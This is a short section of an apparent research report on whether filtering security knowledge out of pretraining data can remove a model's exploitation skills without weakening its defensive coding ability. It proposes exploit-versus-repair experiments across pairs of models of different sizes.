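### Skills that attackers and defenders share

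*Open Technical Problems* describes a tentative pattern in past experiments. Filtering out a whole area of science or engineering seems to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, while filtering out a narrow scientific topic or a general tendency such as toxicity does not. It is still unclear whether filtering would leave such a gap in computer security, where dangerous and useful skills overlap.

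Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and they often exploit a flaw to confirm it is real. A narrow filter would leave the ordinary programming knowledge that attackers also use, and a filter broad enough to remove that knowledge would make the model worse at writing and repairing software.

Testing a larger pair of models could measure this trade-off directly. For each flaw in a set of practice programs, the models would try to exploit it in one task and repair it in another. If the filter lowered both scores by the same amount, it would have removed general security skill. If it lowered only the exploit score, the two skills would be more separable than many researchers expect. Small models that can do neither task would score zero on both.

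Testing one pair of models would not show whether the result holds as models improve. In the loss-based studies, filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, but a more capable agent might predict text about attacks badly and still work out an attack by experimenting on the target. Researchers would need to test pairs of at least two sizes, each able to complete some of the tasks, and check whether the gap in success between the paired agents grows or shrinks with size.
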